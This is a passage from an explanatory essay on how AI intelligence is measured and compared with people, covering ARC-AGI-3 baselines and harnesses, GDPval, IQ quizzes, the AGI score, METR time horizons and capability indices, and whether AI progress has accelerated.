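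But it is only a claim about order, so it can't support a comparison of gaps like the one in Chalmers's definition of AI++. The page also mentions the Moon landings, which are better evidence about large groups of people with libraries and factories than about any one human brain.

### One test for every kind of system

In 2010 the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, intended for any system and based on a more practical version of universal intelligence. It starts with simple, fast environments, which become more complex when the subject does well and simpler when it does badly. The examiner can stop at any time and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The environments are designed so that random actions earn zero on average and the subject can always still affect its rewards, so one early mistake can't ruin the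 result.

In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their colleagues gave a simplified version to 20 people and to Q-learning, a basic program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Each subject moved between a few connected cells and had to learn from experience where the rewards would be. Two other characters, Good and Evil, left rewards and penalties as they moved between the cells. People saw coloured symbols on a screen, while the program received the same information as data.

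The people and the program got similar average scores, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers didn't conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They suspected that the exercises were too simple, and noted that carrying knowledge from one exercise to the next added little to the score. Good and Evil also followed fixed patterns, so doing well didn't require understanding other minds.

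Researchers need other evidence before they blame a test for a machine's good result. If they reject every test that contradicts their expectations, testing can't teach them anything. In this case, they had plenty. The people who took the test could also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new card game, and the program could do none of these. It is more likely that a handful of small exercises missed something than that all the other evidence was misleading.

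### Generality and capability

In a 2021 paper, Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues distinguished capability from generality, which the phrase "general intelligence" combines. They plotted each system's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is higher when the success rate falls more sharply, so a fully general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The table shows two imaginary systems.

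| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| System B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3 |

System A is completely general but can't do anything hard. System B might be a specialist that solves every problem in mathematics and none in languages. The two are equally capable, so a single score would hide their difference in generality. Unlike g, measures of capability and generality can describe one system without comparing it to a population. Researchers who applied both measures to people, other animals and AI systems found that high capability didn't always go with high generality.

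The method needs a difficulty scale that suits every system. If a task's difficulty is the share of people who fail it, people will tend to look general and machines will tend to look like specialists, because different tasks are hard for machines. The results also depend on how much difficulty each level covers. If levels 4 to 6 each covered twice as much difficulty as each of levels 1 to 3, B's capability would rise to 4.5 while A's stayed at 3.

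Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to test how fast a system improves with experience. A calculator is very good at arithmetic but never gets better at it, so by this measure it has no intelligence. However, comparing how much two systems have improved requires a scale with equal steps.

Wang accepts that comparisons may yield only a partial order and that no single test will settle them. If a number is necessary, he suggests using the percentage of comparable systems that a system outranks, which would change as new systems appeared.

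### Prediction as a common definition

Perhaps researchers need a better definition of intelligence before they can build a better test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six candidate definitions, including ones based on IQ scores, reward and the ability to learn efficiently. Chen then proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. He includes the second ability because a system could make excellent forecasts and never act on them.

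Chen judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a definition should be similar to the ordinary concept, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. Carnap held that a definition of this kind is more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would not be similar to the ordinary concept of intelligence.

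By these standards, Chen's proposal does well on fruitfulness, because people, animals and machines all make predictions that researchers can check. It is also fairly close to the ordinary concept of intelligence, although its use of "benefit" fits less well. Two investors who make the same forecast will gain different amounts if one has more money, but few people would call the richer one more intelligent.

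Exactness is the hardest criterion to meet. A weather model predicts storms better than any person, but a person is better at predicting how a friend will take bad news, so a single scale requires someone to decide how much each kind of prediction counts. It also requires a decision about how to rank a system that predicts better but benefits less. The definition supports only a partial order until someone makes both choices, and the resulting weights would be as open to dispute as those that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary.

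## How are AI systems compared with people?

Most comparisons between AI systems and people use a human baseline, which is the recorded performance of a specified sample of people on a test. Others use published norms or a written description of what a capable adult can do. The table lists four methods.

| Method | People | Tasks | Recent result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa Norway IQ quiz | The people behind the quiz's norms | Visual patterns | 145 for two models (April 2026) | The models solve more of these puzzles than most people do |
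| AGI score | A "well-educated adult", with no sample | Ten broad abilities | 57% for GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 but falls short of the adult standard |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Work from 44 occupations | Wins or ties in 70.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.2's work is usually at least as good as one professional's |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten members of the public per game | Games without instructions | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on an adapted setup (November 2026) | Overall, the model needs no more moves than the median person who finishes |

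### IQ tests for language models

The website Tracking AI gives language models an IQ quiz from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro shared the top score of 145 in April. Aigazine reports 147 for the older GPT-5.2 Pro, a score that about one in 1,200 people would reach.

Anyone can take the quiz online, so models may have seen its questions and answers in their training data. Tracking AI therefore also uses an offline test of its own. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, it scored 136 on the Mensa quiz but 116 on the offline test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 would score 136 or higher, and about one in seven would score 116 or higher. Leaked questions may explain the gap, but the offline test could also be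 harder. Giving both tests to people who had seen neither would help to settle this, because they should score about the same on both if the norms match.

Human norms are a problem even when the test questions haven't leaked. Jaš (2025) placed models' scores on the human IQ curve and found that recent models were often in the top tenth. That ranking estimates how many people would do worse on the test, but not what else the models can do. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) similarly argues that passing the bar exam predicts how competent a law graduate will be, but shows only that a language model can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions.

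Norming the quiz on models wouldn't solve the problem. The median model would then have an IQ of 100 by definition, however many people it outperformed. It is also unclear which models should count as the population, since a developer can release ten near-copies in a week and shift every other model's rank.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a much wider set of tasks. It defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100.

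| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and tied on three, so it dominates GPT-4 on this list. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, but the weights affect the size of the lead. If speed had half the total weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 28% and GPT-5 would score 45%, which is 1.6 times as much instead of 2.1 times.

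Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that some abilities matter more than others. He doubts that a system that couldn't store any new memories could be called generally intelligent, yet it would lose 10 points, the same as one that scored zero for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the arithmetic mean for letting strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean would prevent this, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, because neither earned any points for memory storage.

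The theory behind the list doesn't determine the weights either. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) takes its categories from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensory and motor abilities. A chatbot without a body could lose most of that half. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than physical equipment.

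These objections don't affect the definition of AGI. As long as no weight is zero, a system reaches 100% only by getting full marks for every ability. The weights affect only how far a system appears to be from that standard.

Well-educated adults may not meet the standard themselves. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many graduates could answer one of these, but few could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't mean the combined knowledge of all well-educated people, but an individual would still need full marks in ten areas to score 100%. If graduates averaged 75%, a machine scoring 80% would be above the average graduate and still fall short of "AGI". Exceeding the standard also earns no extra credit, so a system that proved famous conjectures would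 get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own answers. Other experts in the same occupation then compared these answers with a model's, without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons.

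The method only requires judging which piece of work is better, so nobody has to put legal briefs and care plans on a common scale. But the 70.9% figure could mean that the model matches or beats about 71% of professionals at every task, or that it matches or beats every professional at about 71% of the tasks. Having several professionals do each task would help show which.

Counting ties as successes also raises the figure. If two professionals are equally good and a fifth of their comparisons are ties, each wins or ties 60% of the time. At that tie rate, a model has to win or tie more than 60% of the time, not just 50%, to show that its work is better.

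Most jobs also involve more than completing a well-specified task. A professional can ask the client what a vague instruction means and revise the work over several weeks. In GDPval, models received full instructions at the start and were judged on a single answer. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, which leaves open whether that model meets the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter.

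### How ARC-AGI-3 set its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The games are turn-based, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this rule and does not mean that anyone could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that many more than two people completed most of the games.

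A game can meet this standard even if most people would fail to complete it. If each player has a 20% chance of completing a game, at least two in a group of ten will succeed 62% of the time.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the "upper median" as the baseline. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline is more demanding on levels that few people completed. If all ten people tested finish a level, the baseline is the sixth-best result, but if only three finish, it is the second best.

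At launch, the baseline had been the second-best player out of ten, as The Decoder reported. The difference can be large. Suppose the second-best player takes 20 actions on a level, the upper median is 30, and a model also takes 30. The score for a level is

(baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

so the model gets 44% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one.

Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. A model gets a limited bonus for using fewer actions than the baseline. This bonus can make up for levels where it used more, so a model can score 100% overall without matching the baseline on every level.

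The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily, but squaring can also change the ranking of two models. This can happen if model A matches the baseline on one level and takes four times as many actions on another, while model B takes one and a half times as many on both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average without squaring | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Average with squaring | 53.1% | 44.4% |

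Both formulas rank the models the same way on each level, but they differ in how heavily they penalize one very inefficient level compared with two slightly inefficient ones.

### Why one model scored both 100% and 70.3%

The leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, one for each version of the "harness", the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for later models.

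| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

With the standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

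OpenAI had argued for these changes in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had a record of its actions but not of the plan behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), fixing both problems raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

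Continuity seems to matter more than how much the model reasons before each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored on the standard harness with maximum effort.

The foundation has good reasons to distrust special software. In one game, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The Duke team had developed the harness on a few of the public games, so some of the improvement was due to the team rather than the model. Preserving a model's reasoning, by contrast, gives it no hints about any game.

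The adapted harness is probably fairer for comparisons with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different developers, because they all play under the same conditions. On that harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would mix the two setups. According to TNW, many news reports made this mistake in September by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness.

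The 100% score is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a fairly capable member of the public. ARC Prize had already found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. But the score doesn't count thinking time or money. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human players received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, so a completed game cost roughly $20.

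It also shows little about tasks unlike these games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) calls the model's results impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects it to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and their AGI score covers abilities that ARC-AGI-3 barely touches, such as hearing and factual knowledge.

### How the choice of people changes the verdict

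A machine can be better than one group of people and worse than another on the same test. Suppose an ability follows a normal distribution among adults, and we measure it in standard deviations above the adult average. Suppose also that experts average 2 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares both groups with a machine that scores 2.5, equivalent to an IQ of about 138.

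| Reference group | Expected ability | Is the machine better? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 0 | Yes |
| Best of 10 adults | 1.5 | Yes |
| Best of 24 adults | 1.9 | Yes |
| Average expert | 2.0 | Yes |
| Best of 24 experts | 3.0 | No |
| Best of 1,000 adults | 3.2 | No |
| Best of eight billion people | Over 6 | No |

The average expert is about as good as the best of 24 ordinary adults, so an "expert" baseline isn't necessarily harder to beat than a "best human in our sample" baseline.

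"Better than everyone tested" is also a much weaker claim than "better than everyone". On average, 4% of a population is better than the best member of a random sample of 24. If the population is everyone alive, that is 320 million people. This percentage depends only on rank, so it holds even if the ability isn't normally distributed.

The best score in a sample also tends to exaggerate the ability of the person who got it, because that person was probably lucky as well as able. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, the person with the top score out of 24 has an expected ability 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, not 1.9. Developers can also benefit from luck by reporting the best of several runs. On the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at the four highest reasoning settings, and the headlines used 99.9%.

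A human baseline can combine several people's results, and the combined score might be higher than any one person's because different people can solve different puzzles. LeGris (2024) studied people's performance on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the series. On average, they solved 76.2% of the puzzles in the training set and 64.2% in the evaluation set. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. Human performance was therefore about 70% for an average person and 99% for a group that got credit whenever any member succeeded. A machine scoring 85% would do better than the average person but worse than the group.

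The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, required that at least two people solve each puzzle within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that its human testers weren't a representative sample. They may have been better or worse at puzzles than the public, so a machine that beat their average wouldn't necessarily beat the public's.

A claim that an AI system is "human-level" would be clearer if it specified both the people and the tasks. *Intelligence*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, suggests the form "it outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks". Someone must still decide who is skilled and how to count the tasks, but a claim in this form is much easier to check.

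### Time, tools, payment and attempts

Even with the right sample of people, a human baseline can be misleading if they take the test under different conditions from the machine. Published reports often give too little information to check this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 benchmarks that test how well models understand images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, two gave no score for it, only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one stated the screen resolution.

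Scores depend on how many attempts are allowed. Someone with a 40% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has a 78% chance of solving it within three, if the attempts are independent. A machine given one attempt could therefore score lower than people given three, even if it were better on any single attempt.

People tested on ARC-AGI-3 had one attempt per game. They were asked to stop after 20 minutes and cut off after 30. The time limit probably had little effect, because the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. Some people who failed might have succeeded if they had kept trying, so motivation may have mattered more than the limit.

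The $5 bonus for each completed game was meant to motivate participants, but it encouraged a few to abandon hard games quickly and look for easier ones. The foundation excluded their sessions. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but it makes the remaining sample more persistent than the general public.

People played without external tools, and the foundation's official tests didn't give models any either. However, a model that runs on its developer's servers might use tools there without the foundation knowing. In other tests, whether people should have tools depends on the claim being tested. For example, it makes sense to give accountants a spreadsheet when testing whether a machine can replace them, but not when testing mental arithmetic.

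*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who compare a system with people to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the system's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details about their tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

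## Can AI ability be measured in equal steps?

Tests that compare AI with people show who is ahead at one moment. Forecasters and governments also want to know how fast AI is improving, and the answer is often given as a multiple. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Such a claim compares two increases in ability, so it needs an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences in ability, but it doesn't need a true zero.

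Perrier wants researchers to declare four things with every measurement: the systems, the numbers, the rule that links them, and the changes to the numbers that would not affect what they represent. These permitted changes determine whether "twice as fast" is meaningful. Perrier classes leaderboards as ordinal scales, and training time, energy use and parameter counts as ratio scales. Perrier lists only one interval scale of ability and calls it "hypothetical".

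If the scores only rank the models, we can remove the acceleration from any single series of records, for example by replacing each record score with the date a model first reached it. The models stay in the same order, but the record now rises by exactly one year per year.

Comparing models at the same score is safer than comparing gaps between scores. Suppose one company's models reach a given score nine months after another's, or with a third of the computing power. Rescaling the scores in any way that preserves their order leaves both figures unchanged, because equal scores stay equal.

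### Time horizons

METR rates tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times mostly come from paid professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

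ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then h ÷ t.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | Even | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
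| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A second model with an h of 90 minutes and a β of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. The second model would rank lower at 50% reliability and higher at 80%, so even the order can depend on the reliability required.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and a model usually works for several times less than that. A model may not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

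*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

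METR released a new version in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

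### Is each doubling the same step?

Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's. But if each extra minute represented the same gain in ability, the 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than the 293 minutes from no ability to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd, since a single version update would have added more ability than the whole previous history of AI.

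Counting doublings gives a more believable picture. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. Another reason to prefer this scale, according to Lewis, is that the time people need seems to multiply as tasks get steadily harder. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as able.

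Another argument, for which Lewis cites Toby Ord, treats a long task as a chain of small steps, each of which must succeed. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. But we would still have to decide whether cutting errors from 20% to 10% is the same improvement as cutting them from 2% to 1%.

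The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of task length cuts a model's odds of success by the same factor, whether the task takes a minute or a day. Lewis doubts this, because the curve predicts more success on short tasks than models achieve. The short and long tasks come from different collections, and the long ones seem to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If we edit Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. The edited model does at least as well on every task and better on some, yet it gets a lower score. This is a problem for ranking models as well as for measuring the distances between them.

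Claims about the pace of AI progress depend heavily on whether it is measured in hours or doublings. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026, so the number of doublings per year roughly doubled. The increase is larger in hours. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour, then grows 3.3-fold in the first year and tenfold in the second. It gains 2.3 hours in the first year and 29.7 in the second, about 13 times as many. If it had grown 3.3-fold in both years, with no change in the doubling time, the second year would still have added 3.3 times as many hours as the first.

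Growth on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than METR-style estimates for the same models. Naam also finds that this ratio is growing rather than constant, so the doubling time on METR's tasks isn't a good guide to the doubling time on the companies' own work.

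### Capability indices

Models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, which makes it hard to follow progress for long on any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* solves this by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

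where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). It resembles the Rasch model, but each benchmark has its own slope.

Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks, and one model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. Its capability is then 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. If an earlier model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a later model scored 50% on the new one, the later model is 3 units more capable, even if neither was tested on the other benchmark.

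The fit stays the same if one adds the same number to every C and D, or divides every C and D by some number and multiplies every α by it. The researchers fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but Lewis notes that the current ECI gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the scores don't show that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4. Neither kind of rescaling changes the ratios of gaps between scores, so o1-mini, at 2.16, remains about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

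These are the changes that an interval scale allows, but the equal steps come from the formula and not from the data. Suppose we replace each C with c = e^C and each D with d = e^D. The formula

score = c^α ÷ (c^α + d^α)

then predicts exactly the same scores. Equal steps in C have become equal ratios in c, and no benchmark result could show which version has the right spacing. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* makes the related point that ability, in models of this kind, is a parameter that the chosen formula defines. Even formulas that predict different scores can be hard to tell apart. Lewis cites a comparison in which the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling explained 86.8%.

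The index also converts fairly well into time horizons. The researchers found that a model with index score C has a horizon of roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, so steady growth on the index means exponential growth in the horizon. The table applies this conversion to GPT-4 (March 2023), o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The last column compares the monthly gain from o1 to GPT-5 with the monthly gain from GPT-4 to o1.

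| Scale | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5 | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability C | 1.60 | 2.28 | 2.65 | 1.4 |
| Predicted horizon (minutes) | 3.8 | 46 | 181 | 8.3 |
| −1/C | −0.63 | −0.44 | −0.38 | 0.86 |

The three models stay in the same order on all three scales, but progress speeds up slightly on the first, speeds up enormously on the second and slows down on the third, −1/C. Nobody has proposed −1/C as a measure of ability, but the first two scales are both in regular use.

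Intuition doesn't settle how large the steps between models are. On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people were less impressed by it. Lewis accepts that we can judge some gaps roughly, much as we can tell that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Such rough judgments are enough to reject extreme rescalings, but probably not to distinguish a pace of 1.4 from a pace of 1.

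### Did progress speed up?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models gained 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, the paper's method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration would disappear if we counted each unit below the April 2024 level as 1.95 units.

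There may be a good reason to stretch the scale this way. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, just as companies began training models in these areas. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones, so they may exaggerate recent gains. METR's tasks also switch from one collection to another at about the same point, so the speed-up in time horizons may not be independent confirmation. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the formula may have properly corrected for the steeper slopes.

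Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for these conditions. Lewis attributes the exception to WeirdML being a single benchmark with a relatively gentle slope.

Comparing companies gives firmer evidence that something changed. The running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began gaining ECI points about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

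Suppose companies A and B both go from level 1 to level 2 in the first year, and then A reaches level 4 in the second year while B reaches level 3. No single rescaling of the levels can make both companies' progress steady. A's progress is steady only if the step from 2 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2, and B's is steady only if the step from 2 to 3 equals it too. Levels 3 and 4 would then have the same value, which contradicts their order. At least one company must have changed pace, but we can't tell from the ranking which one or by how much.

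The thread suggests that the speed-up at Anthropic came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had adopted earlier. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of it. METR's estimate of "twice as fast" also relies on a version of the ECI, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that a one-off jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast fits the published points well. These estimates assume that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability, so the true uncertainty about "twice" is wider. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

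### Scales based on what tasks require

A time horizon rates each task only by how long it takes a human. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents ADeLe, a set of scales that rates each task on many requirements, including various kinds of knowledge and reasoning. A question might need only level 1 knowledge but level 4 reasoning. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time.

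Each level has a written description, so new releases don't change what the levels mean. If a model can handle level 4 reasoning and its predecessor could handle only level 3, that comparison holds however the levels are renumbered, as long as their order is kept, and a reader can look up what level 4 involves. But the levels may not be equally spaced, so a gain of two levels in a year isn't necessarily twice as much progress as a gain of one.

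Keeping the scales separate also means that there is no overall rate of progress to report until someone chooses how to weight them.

### Multiples of computing power

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

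The model needed roughly 100 hours of computing for every 230 the best expert needed to reach an equally good result. This ratio stays the same under any rescaling of the results that preserves their order, because it only requires the two results to be equally good. But it is a ratio of computing power, not necessarily of intelligence, just as an engineer who designs a bridge with half the steel is not necessarily twice as intelligent as other engineers.

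The multiple can also depend on the problem. A novice and an expert might both solve an easy problem with one experiment, but the novice might never solve a hard problem that the expert can, and the multiple would then be infinite.

Models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it started doubling every six weeks, the savings in computing power would be accelerating. But we still wouldn't know whether the models' research judgment was improving faster, since each further saving might be easier or harder to achieve than the last.

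Researchers measure progress in training methods in a similar way, by how much less computing power a new model needs to match an old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. This estimate assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, so it depends on the spacing of the index. The paper also compares models within narrow bands of capability, which requires little more than a ranking. Those results were much less precise, ranging from twofold to 400-fold with a median of about tenfold.

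### Pretraining loss

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly they predict it. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of e^0.69, or 2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI companies use loss as a shared measure, because he thinks most of AI's intelligence comes from training better predictors.

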